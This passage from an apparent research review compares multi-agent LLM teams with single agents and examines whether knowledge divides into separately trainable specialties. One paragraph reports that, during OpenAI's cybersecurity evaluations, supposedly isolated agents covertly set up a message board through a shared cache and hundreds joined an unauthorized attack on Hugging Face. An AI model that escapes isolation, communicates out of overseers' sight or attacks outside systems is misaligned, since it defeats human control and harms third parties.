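None of the six benchmarks has agents deal with customers, as many commercial agents must. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested whether the 45% rule also holds in that setting, after publicly registering their plan. The language model GPT-5.2 played the customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The score depended mainly on whether the company's database, or the customer's device, ended up in the right state.

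Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy. All three members of the team ran on the same model. Yang and Shi made this comparison for six models, using 50 tasks in each domain and three attempts at each task.

Thirteen pairings of a model with a domain passed the technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other. In the main analysis, which covers 12 pairings, the team scored 28 percentage points lower on average. Only two single agents scored clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team will help. Both were in telecom, and the team did worse in both, scoring 19% against the single agent's 33% with GPT-5-nano and 12% against 34% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

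The rule correctly predicted that the team would lose in all ten pairings clearly above 45%, but the simpler rule that a single agent always wins would have done the same. Yang and Shi could not tell whether teams lose more as models improve. A simple comparison can create a false pattern, because a bad run by the single agent lowers its score and raises the team's apparent gain. Yang and Shi therefore judged each model's ability by its scores in the other two domains. Their estimate was compatible with the team's gain falling steeply, staying flat or rising modestly.

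The result of such a comparison depends heavily on what is held constant. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Each member of a team has to read its own instructions and background, so an equal limit on total tokens would mostly penalize the team for rereading. Yang and Shi therefore limited only the tokens the team wrote, including its hidden reasoning. They set the limit at four times what the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile).

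The teams often exhausted even this budget. With Gemini 3 Flash in telecom, the single agent succeeded 91% of the time and the team 11%, and the team ran out of budget in 68% of conversations. Over the 13 pairings, conversations that ran out of budget accounted for about three-quarters of the average drop in success rate.

Yang and Shi then removed the limit for the three weakest single agents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's telecom team, which had been 22 points behind, matched the single agent but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. The same team can therefore lose badly to a single agent or tie with it, depending on how many tokens it is allowed to write. The limit mattered less for GPT-5-nano, whose telecom team was still 10 points behind without it and whose airline team was roughly level either way.

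Another control helps separate the effects of planning from those of dividing the work. A single agent had to plan and review every action, as the team did, but kept everything in one context. Under the team's budget, this agent scored 36% in telecom with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with the team's 12%, so planning and review alone evidently did little harm.

The team had a serious handicap, though, because the orchestrator had to instruct the database agent without access to the tool definitions. Of the orchestrator's instructions to change a record, about 13% named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as issued. The registered plan required 90%. When the orchestrator was given the definitions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 instructions exactly, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix. Their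 result is good evidence against using an orchestrator that lacks the tool definitions, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

The model that simulates the customer may also affect the comparison. When GPT-4.1 played the airline's customers instead of GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano's score as a single agent fell from 43% to 37%, and its team scored 10 points higher than the single agent. This was the only clear gain for a team in the study, and the difference between the two simulators could be due to chance.

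### What coordination costs in tokens

Companies that report large gains from teams rarely hold computation constant. Yang and Shi cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system as an example of large gains from a system that used many times as many tokens as a single agent. Kim and colleagues, citing the same account, put the increase at fifteenfold. A single agent given many more tokens could also search for longer, or attempt the task several times and choose the most common answer. Anthropic's gain is therefore a good reason to use the system if the answers are worth the cost, but it doesn't measure how much teamwork contributed.

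Kim and colleagues controlled computation fairly loosely. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for both teams and single agents. Yet centralized teams took an average of 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for single agents. Centralized teams also needed about three times as many tokens per success as single agents, and hybrid teams needed five times as many. Yang and Shi found no sign of a limit enforced during each attempt, so some of the gains in financial analysis may come from extra computation.

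Studies with tighter limits on compute tend to favor the single agent. Tran and Kiela at Stanford, whose work is described in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, found that a single agent almost always did at least as well as the best of five team designs with the same compute budget. They tested four models on two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. In theory, an agent that keeps all its reasoning in one place has access to everything a team would have, and loses nothing when passing messages. This argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of a long context, which real models don't. They get worse at picking out what matters as the context grows, so a team that gives each member a short, relevant extract can have an advantage.

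### Small models against a larger one

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters directed three helpers, which searched the web, ran code and read files. Every component used a Qwen3 model. The single agents had the same tools, but the team had an advantage because its orchestrator worked from a structured summary of the results so far, while the single agents reread the full conversation at every turn.

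The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the orchestrator or single agent could reason step by step before acting.

| System | GAIA (assistant tasks) | GPQA (graduate science) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MuSiQue (linked facts) | HLE (very hard expert questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B single agent with tools | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 8B team | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
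| 32B single agent with tools | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

The small team clearly beat the larger model only in mathematics, where it led by about six problems if the AIME set had 60, as the percentages suggest. It tied on GAIA and was slightly behind on the other three benchmarks. This is still a good result against a model four times the size, and the team also beat the single agent of its own size on every benchmark. Some of that improvement may come from the summary, which a single agent could also use.

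The summary also reversed the usual pattern of token use. Counting everything the models read and wrote, the team used between 9,100 and 11,700 tokens per question, while the 8B single agent used 19,500 when reasoning. Rereading the conversation used more tokens than coordination in this experiment. Yang and Shi's budget would not reflect that saving because it excludes tokens read.

Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's capacity matters more than that of the helpers. On GAIA, an 8B orchestrator that reasoned before acting scored 23.0% with 1.7B helpers and 23.6% with 32B ones. For a small orchestrator, the ability to reason before delegating seems to matter most. Allowing the orchestrator to reason raised the all-8B team's score from 12.7% to 23.0%. The orchestrator's size mattered much less. When every component could reason, replacing the 8B orchestrator with a 32B model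 while keeping 8B helpers lowered the score from 24.8% to 21.2%.

Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus. When they mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams, those with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, in all three companies' model families. The tasks may explain the difference, because a worker needs more ability to track down obscure information over many web pages than to run a short program or a single search. If so, the importance of a strong orchestrator depends on how much judgment the delegated work requires.

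### From one agent to eight

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents from one to eight while keeping the underlying model the same. The model itself wrote a different personality, set of beliefs and supposed area of expertise for each agent. The agents took turns in a group discussion for three rounds, and the first agent then gave the final answer.

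With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the group of agents grew. With models of 70 or 72 billion parameters, it often improved at first and then declined. Large groups reduced accuracy most on reasoning tasks such as abstract algebra and formal logic, because one wrong step can make the later steps wrong. On philosophy questions, Llama 3.1 70B got worse as the group grew but partly recovered with eight agents, when those repeating the standard answer outnumbered the mistaken ones.

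A larger group also produces a longer conversation, which could cause the decline by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues padded shorter conversations with neutral text until all had the same length. Qwen2.5 72B's score in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They attribute the decline to coordination overhead. But each subject had only 17 questions, repeated three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51. The same rise and fall across several subjects is stronger evidence than the result in any one subject.

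Letting any agent in the discussion respond to any other gave somewhat higher peaks but the same general pattern. On hard competition mathematics, one model reasoning step by step did far better than the group conversation. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents breaking up a line of thought that one of them could have followed to the end.

The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted it as about 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724 for *n* agents, which predicts roughly 157 turns for a team of ten. They argue that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. The limit was less strict in their tests with up to nine agents, where one small Gemini model did best with seven.

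### Copies and different skills

An economic model helps to explain what teams of copies lack. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, which raises the output of a team of any size, from coordination, which determines how well a team grows. In their main example, work requires both coding and writing. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

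*L* = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing).

The harmonic mean stays low if either skill is low. A coder with skills of 9 and 1 has a competence of only 1.8, and a group of identical coders has the same. An equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. With *m* members and an average coordination ability of *c*, output per member is

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1).

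The second factor represents the benefits of dividing work, which level off as the team grows. The third represents coordination losses, which keep increasing if *c* is below 1. The best team size is then 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, which is six when *c* is 0.75. If *c* is above 1, a larger team always produces more per member.

In this model, whose figures are illustrative, a coder working alone produces 3.6 units, each member of a team of six coders produces 5.0, and each member of a team of three coders and three writers produces 13.8. Most of the gain comes from combining different skills, which copies of one model cannot supply. But a team of generalists with a skill of 5 in both coding and writing would match the mixed team if they coordinated equally well, and generalists with a skill of 6 in both would do better. Specialization helps only if it makes each member good enough at its own work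 to make up for its weakness elsewhere.

Real teams appear to be below the threshold of *c* = 1. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord (2026) that a team's output grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so a team ten times as large would produce only three to five times as much. They point out that the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the main reason for using many agents.

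Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of models on BrowseComp-Plus, some of which combined models from different companies. Centralized mixtures scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralized mixtures gained 2 points, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member. But the models differed mainly in overall strength, so the weaker one usually had no special skill to contribute. The researchers leave teams of models fine-tuned for different domains to future work.

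### Training agents to divide the work

All these experiments took existing models and told them how to cooperate. Developers can also train agents as a team, so that they learn when to split up a problem and which agents to rely on. Imas and colleagues, drawing on comments by OpenAI researchers, report that this is difficult because the agents easily end up working independently during training.

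One plausible reason is that delegation helps only if the other agents can already do their part. Early in training, an agent that hands over half a problem may get back something useless, while one that attempts the whole problem sometimes succeeds. Training then rewards working alone, so the agents get better at solving whole problems but never get enough practice at sharing them.

OpenAI's largest public example shows that agents can still work together productively. About 10,000 of them ran for 88 hours and used some 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI solved in 2026. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Brown, an OpenAI researcher, about the work. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* (许), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports Brown's view that the agents can divide up work, review one another and form hierarchies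 on their own. They also duplicate effort and lose information when they communicate. Brown gave the multi-agent approach at most 10% of the credit for the solution and said the main reason was a very strong general model.

Agents have also coordinated when nobody wanted them to. Imas and colleagues report that during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up a message board through a shared software cache. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined an unauthorized attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents could clearly organize a large joint effort, but training them to do so reliably and on the assigned task is harder.

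The Decoder describes a method called M-GRPO, which trains a main agent together with its sub-agents and rewards each according to its role. The main agent's reward depends on the quality of the final answer. A sub-agent's reward depends both on how well it did its own job and on how much it contributed to the overall result. The agents can train on separate servers, but they have to share their attempts through a common database, and what one agent learns depends on how the others behave. Their training processes are therefore partly linked, which Drexler hoped to avoid.

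## Whether knowledge and skills divide into separately learnable parts

The experiments on teams of agents mostly used copies of one model, so they provide little evidence about the second step of Drexler's inference, that many bodies of knowledge depend little on one another. If he is right, a developer can train a chemistry model and an accounting model separately and lose little. But if both subjects depend on a large body of shared knowledge, each model must learn that knowledge itself or go without it.

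### Nearly decomposable systems

The usual starting point for this question is near decomposability, an idea from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A system is *nearly decomposable* if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on something like their average behavior.

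Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, each room has roughly one temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

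Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values in the matrix of *r* form square blocks along the diagonal. The building is nearly decomposable if every value outside those blocks is below some small number ε. With a smaller ε, the approximation is better but fewer systems qualify. Very few conceivable systems would pass a strict test, but Simon thought many natural ones do.

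He also used a story about two watchmakers to explain why we should expect such systems. Hora and Tempus both make watches with 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. An unfinished assembly falls to pieces when its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. With a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus completes about 44 watches in a million attempts, while Hora completes nine out of every ten units he starts.

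Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. His estimate assumes Hora adds only five parts per attempt, but most attempts reach the full ten. The exact expected number of parts added for an assembly of *n* parts is (0.99^−*n* − 1)/0.01. This formula gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies, a ratio of about 2,000, which is still enough to put Tempus out of business.

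In machine learning, the closest equivalent to the telephone calls that interrupted the watchmakers is later training that overwrites what a model has already learned. A finished specialist that gets no further training is safe from this, like one of Hora's completed units. But the analogy is limited because Hora already knew which ten parts belonged together, and his method needed no more parts than Tempus's. Separate learners that need the same groundwork must each learn it, which adds to the total amount of learning required.

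Simon allowed for an exception of this kind in his discussion of the economy. The price of a good depends mainly on a few other goods and some broad averages, so the economy is nearly decomposable, except that consumption has strong links to almost every industry. He also suggested that the world may look hierarchical because people can't understand the parts that aren't. He doubted this was the whole explanation, but it is a reason for caution about academic subjects, whose boundaries may partly reflect how much one person can learn.

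### Chemists and accountants

Drexler describes knowledge as having much the same structure, using the example of human professions such as those of chemists and accountants. He argues for parallel learning because fields overlap little and because people learn too slowly to cover the vast amount there is to know any other way. He thinks considerations similar to the second reason apply to machines.

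That second reason weakens the analogy. People would have to specialize even if all knowledge were tightly connected, because nobody lives long enough to learn everything, whereas a machine can take in the literature of both professions in a single training run. Chemists and accountants also share many years of schooling before they specialize, so their example shows that the last stage of learning divides well but is much weaker evidence about the earlier stages.

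In 2019, Drexler went further and said he expected diminishing returns from applying one system's ability to generalize across the full range of human knowledge. He found it hard to imagine what generalization on that scale could mean. Large language models have since become a fairly clear example of it.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* presents his newer picture, in which increasingly specialized domains surround a compact core of general principles. Each domain has its own core and outer layers, and the structure branches, perhaps exponentially. He concedes that training models to learn "everything" at once "has proved unexpectedly powerful".

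Like consumption in Simon's economy, the core connects to everything, but the rest might still be nearly decomposable once the core is set aside. This claim is more plausible than the one about professions. If it is true, training near the core should help in many domains, and training on one outer branch should have little effect on another. Researchers can check both effects, but Drexler offers no measurements of either.

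### End-to-end training and foundation models

Shah objected that end-to-end training tends to beat structured designs, and he saw robotics going the same way as vision and language. An old-fashioned translation system shows why, with one stage that parses the sentence, one that looks up words and one that writes the result. If developers build the stages separately, they have to decide in advance what each stage passes to the next, and mistakes in the final translation don't help improve the parser. End-to-end training sends the error signal back through every stage, so the stages adapt to each other.

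Shah's examples are good evidence against splitting one task into separately trained stages, but weaker evidence against training different tasks separately. Drexler accepted end-to-end training for individual tasks, but pointed out that a broad system performs many of them. He found it implausible that the best way to develop a system capable of both witty conversation and skillful driving was to apply reinforcement learning to a single system. Shah's examples don't show that translation and driving systems should be trained together, unless the work needs both skills at once.

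Barnett objected that specialists in different domains should share their groundwork. A model that supplies this groundwork is called a *foundation model*, and Barnett thought the 2019 report had neglected such models. A foundation model is in effect Drexler's general core, learned once for all the specialists. Barnett still expected the process to end in specialists because they are cheaper to run. He thought a fairly small model could translate acceptably, whereas running a company might require the most general model available.

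Even a shared start has limits. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a 2-billion-parameter model for one language. Models that started from a multilingual checkpoint were better at first, but models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the checkpoint, which favors the shared start. But most of the languages had made up only 1.4% of the checkpoint's training data, and a better checkpoint might have kept its lead for longer. The paper doesn't explain why the models trained from scratch pulled ahead, but the result suggests that a shared start is most valuable when each specialist gets little further training.

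The strongest public models of late 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all generalists. They show that one system can be very good at an enormous range of subjects, which Drexler had doubted. But no comparably funded collection of separately trained specialists exists, so we can't tell whether joint training is the best use of the money. Drexler attributes the generalists' success partly to where experts work. The people who could choose training data for a specialized field and judge the results are mostly in hospitals, universities and engineering departments. AI companies lack that expertise, so it was easier for them to make a general model larger.

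A generalist may also have learned some of its skills separately. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained separate models on different domains and then combined them, while the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mixed the domains during reinforcement learning.

### How learning one task changes another

A model with two parameters is enough to show how transfer and interference arise. The gradient of a task's loss is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and each training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For a small step, the loss changes by the dot product of the gradient and the change in the parameters.

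Suppose the gradients of two tasks are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). They sum to (−1, 1), so a joint gradient descent step with learning rate η changes the parameters by (η, −η). The first task's loss rises by η and the second's falls by 3η. The average loss falls by η even though the model gets worse at the first task.

The table compares joint training with training each task on its own parameters. It keeps the first task's gradient at (1, 0) and varies the second task's gradient.

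| Second task's gradient | First task's loss, alone | First task's loss, jointly | Second task's loss, alone | Second task's loss, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −η | −2η | −2η | −3η |
| (0, 1) | −η | −η | −η | −η |
| (−2, 1) | −η | +η | −5η | −3η |

The top row shows transfer, since both tasks improve more when trained together than apart. The bottom row shows interference. The first task's loss rises only if *g*₁·*g*₂ is less than −|*g*₁|², where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the two tasks' gradients. A milder conflict would only slow that task's improvement.

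The middle row matters most for Drexler's argument. When two tasks are independent in this sense, training them separately gives exactly the same result as training them together. Separate learners may still finish sooner by working in parallel, but they learn more than a joint learner from the same training step only if the tasks conflict.

Tasks should conflict less in larger models. Two tasks that share only two parameters easily interfere with each other, but a model with billions of parameters has far more ways to improve at one task without disturbing another.

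The angle between gradients is not enough to predict whether tasks will interfere, though. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) measured this angle for mathematics and question answering during joint reinforcement learning. The gradients stayed almost perpendicular, as in the middle row, and the tasks mostly changed different weights, yet performance in mathematics later dropped. The paper suggests that the cause may lie in the internal routes that both tasks use when the model runs. If question answering changes such a route, it can alter how the model does mathematics, even if the weights changed by mathematics training stay the same. Effects can also build up over many steps, which is why *One Step, One Lead* (2026) tracks how consecutive updates alter the probabilities a model gives to its words.

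### Measurements across languages

Languages are convenient for measuring transfer and interference because researchers can add them one at a time and test them all the same way. The *curse of multilinguality* is the loss of performance from adding more languages to a model of fixed size.

Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure how one language affects learning another, they trained models on equal amounts of two languages and counted the tokens needed to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion. They scored the effect as 2 − σ/*d*, where σ is the bilingual model's total and *d* is 42 billion. A model that needs 84 billion tokens scores 0, because it trained on 42 billion in the target language and the other language made no difference. A model that needs 63 billion scores 0.5, which indicates transfer,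 and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5, which indicates interference.

The full matrix covers 1,444 pairings of 38 languages, though the researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. Close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other, and English was among the five best partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. The average was still negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (correlation −0.11). A developer who grouped domains only by how much they gain from each other could therefore leave out one that gains nothing but helps the rest.

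Longpre and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss in each language:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^0.11 / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^−0.04 / *D*^β

Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens per language. The other letters are constants. Adding languages increases the middle term because they have to share the same parameters, and reduces the last term because the model learns something about each language from the others. The first effect shrinks as the model grows.

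By this formula, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens to serve four times as many languages equally well, or 32% fewer tokens per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8. Training four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, would take only slightly more, four times the original compute, if the formula holds equally well for each group. The separate models can be trained in different places, and each takes less compute to run than the joint model, but the developer has to store four models instead of one.

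Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found even less of a "curse of multilinguality". They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion tokens of English, and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave rare languages a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, which they attributed to the poorer quality of the data for those languages.

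Some apparent interference is caused by a shortage of data. When Foroutan and colleagues fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, performance in other languages began to fall once English took up more than about 40% of it. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the total without lowering that performance. An experiment that adds domains to a fixed budget can't separate interference from a shortage of data, because each domain then gets less training.

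*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested a compact model that converts informal spelling into standard spelling. Most languages did best when the model trained on only one to four languages, and some did best alone. The two languages least like the others did best when trained with more languages, which is the opposite of what similarity would predict. The study used one model size, so it can't show whether a larger model could handle more languages.

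Pixel language models, which read text as images, show the effect of size more directly. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks, even though the original languages kept the same amount of data and compute. A larger model trained on many languages then beat all the smaller ones, including those trained on fewer languages. Size can therefore more than make up for the losses, but this doesn't show that the extra languages had become helpful, since a model of the larger size trained on fewer languages might have done better still. Foroutan and colleagues also cite Chuang and colleagues (2025), who found that the curse of multilinguality disappeared as models that link images and text grew.

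In principle, a model needs little extra space for each language. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. In the study's experiments, real models still show the curse, meaning they do worse on each language as more are added, and how much worse depends on the data and compute. The theorem shows that a good arrangement exists, but training may not find it.

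### Measurements across reasoning skills

The evidence from reinforcement learning is more mixed, partly because some skills benefit from almost any training. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. One domain was logic, where the model had to work out who was lying from what several people said. The table shows the gain on each test in percentage points.

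| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

This can be read as a rough version of Simon's matrix. Logic and puzzles look nearly decomposable, because a model gets much better at them only by training on them. Mathematics looks less so, because training on logic improved mathematical performance almost as much as training on mathematics itself.

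Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that training on any of these domains could bring that knowledge out. Some of the shared gain may also come from general habits, such as working through a problem and giving a clear final answer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar split, in which mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables, which are rarer in pretraining data, gained little. This fits Drexler's picture of a core with branches, but it puts much of the core in the pretraining that all the specialists share.

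The order of training also matters if one model learns the domains in turn. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. The reverse order gave 78% in mathematics and 25% in science, compared with 38% in science for a model trained on science alone. As with Tempus, later training had undone some of the earlier learning. Early training can also make later learning harder. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 64% in logic, compared with 88% for a model trained only on logic.

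Mixing the domains avoided most of this damage. A model trained on all three at once scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic, which was slightly worse than the specialist in mathematics but better than the specialists in science and logic. But it had three sets of problems to learn from and probably trained for longer, so its gains may not all come from transfer.

Training on one domain can also seriously harm performance in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a model trained on mathematics improved from 9% to 21% on puzzles while its coding score fell from 67% to 30%. That loss is acceptable in a mathematics specialist if another model writes the code, but a generalist would need some coding practice in its training to prevent it.

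Joint training worked well in *To Mix or To Merge*, which fine-tuned a base model with 4 billion parameters on 14 million examples, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The jointly trained model scored 81.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 77.7% for the mathematics specialist. It also beat the specialists in instruction following and tool use, almost tied in science, and was about two points behind in coding.

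The mathematics result is good evidence of transfer because the joint model trained on less mathematics than the specialist. It trained for 1,000 steps in total, and about a quarter of the problems were mathematics. If the mix followed the size of the datasets, the joint model attempted about 32,000 mathematics problems, compared with 51,000 for the specialist.

Tool use shows why pairwise measurements can be misleading. Training on any one of the other four domains left the tool-use score at about 50%, where it had started. Training on tool use alone raised it to 59.1%, and training on all five domains raised it to 60.7%. The 1.6-point difference is small, but the researchers found similar gains when they merged the tool-use specialist with other specialists. Skills from other domains may help only after a model has had some practice with tools.

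In contrast, *One Step, One Lead* found that joint training did clearly worse than separate training in mathematics, chat and following instructions, and slightly worse in coding. It used a model of the same family and size as the other study, so size can't explain why joint training helped mathematics in one and hurt it in the other. The studies used different mixes of domains, and chat in particular may pull a model away from the long, careful reasoning that helps in mathematics. None of these reinforcement learning comparisons varies model size alone, so the finding that larger models cope better with many languages may not apply to reinforcement learning.

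### Specialists inside one network

Drexler found further support for specialization in a mixture-of-experts translation system that Noam Shazeer and colleagues developed in 2017. Its experts took on different roles without anyone assigning those roles. Drexler concluded that even a task that seems indivisible can lead to a division of labor, and he expected broader tasks to increase the pressure to specialize.

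The experts did divide the labor, but they didn't learn separately. In a typical design, shared layers turn the input into a vector *h*, and the router gives each chosen expert a weight *p*. The output is then

*p*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *p*₂*E*₂(*h*) + …,

where *E*₁(*h*) is the first expert's result. An expert's own parameters change only on the inputs it receives, which protects them from some interference. But every example can change the shared layers, so *h* keeps shifting as the rest of the network learns. The router also compares the experts with one another, so the work that reaches one of them depends on how good the others have become. An expert trained alone would have no stable input and no settled job.

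The experts' specialties also emerged because they reduced the whole network's error, and they don't match the subjects people study. An expert that specializes in one kind of phrase is no closer to being able to do accounting than the rest of the network.

Drexler notes that adding experts to a single network can increase its capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. If languages interfere mainly because they compete for capacity, as the multilingual experiments suggest, developers may be able to avoid much of the interference this way while still training everything together.

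## What limits the training of one general learner

Drexler didn't name his "potential bottlenecks", but there are several candidates. A single learner might need too many sequential training steps, too much computation, or more data than anyone has. Its developers might know too little about each field to choose the data and judge the results. Some skills might be almost impossible to learn from examples of the finished task alone. Interference between domains doesn't need to be listed separately, because its effect is that a joint learner needs more computation or data, or performs worse.

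### Steps that have to happen in order

Each gradient update starts from the parameters from the previous update, so a developer can't run two updates of one model at the same time. The number of updates equals the number of training tokens divided by the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes per update. With more chips, a developer can process a larger batch in the same time and finish in fewer updates, but only up to a limit.

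McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where that point lies. Every batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. In a very small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes an update about twice as useful. In a very large batch the estimate is already almost exact, and doubling the batch wastes computation. If *S*min is the smallest number of updates that can reach a given performance, and *E*min the smallest number of examples, then the actual numbers *S* and *E* satisfy

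(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1.

The *critical batch size* is *E*min/*S*min. The formula gives the following costs:

| Batch size | Updates needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 11 × the minimum | 1.1 × the minimum |
| Critical | 2 × the minimum | 2 × the minimum |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 × the minimum | 11 × the minimum |

Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that size therefore reduces the number of updates by 45% but requires 5.5 times the computation. McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for agents playing the video game Dota 2. They expected this limit to be higher for more complex tasks and to depend little on model size.

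Drexler cites this study in his Future of Humanity Institute report as a reason to think that training times could stay moderate as systems become more capable. But the study also weakens the case for training specialists separately, because a single general learner that can do more of its training in parallel is less likely to be held up by the number of updates.

Newer measurements on language models mostly agree with the 2018 theory, but not with its way of estimating the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues estimated it from the amount of noise in the gradient. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly on two open language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. They resumed training from saved checkpoints of each model, using several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the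 loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. The noise-based estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1B model with a small batch at first and larger ones later. It needed 43% fewer updates than the original run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

The critical batch size depends mainly on how much data a model trains on. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites earlier research in which most of the growth in critical batch size came from larger token budgets. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a formula from a model with 302 million parameters, in which the critical batch is 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens for a run of *D* tokens. The formula's estimates may be too low for newer training methods. It gives about 1.2 million tokens for a run of 10.4 billion,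 but in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a run of that length performed almost as well with a batch of 2 million tokens as with one of 256,000. The larger batch cut the number of updates from about 40,000 to about 5,000.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the time specialists could save. Suppose a single learner needs 10 trillion tokens to cover ten fields. Its critical batch is about 30 million tokens, so it needs about 340,000 updates. Ten specialists that each need a tenth of the data can't use batches that large, so each needs about 100,000 updates. If every update takes equally long, training them in parallel is 3.4 times as fast, not ten times. If half of the 10 trillion tokens are general material that every specialist has to learn, each specialist reads 5.5 trillion tokens and needs about 250,000 updates, which saves only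 about a quarter of the time.

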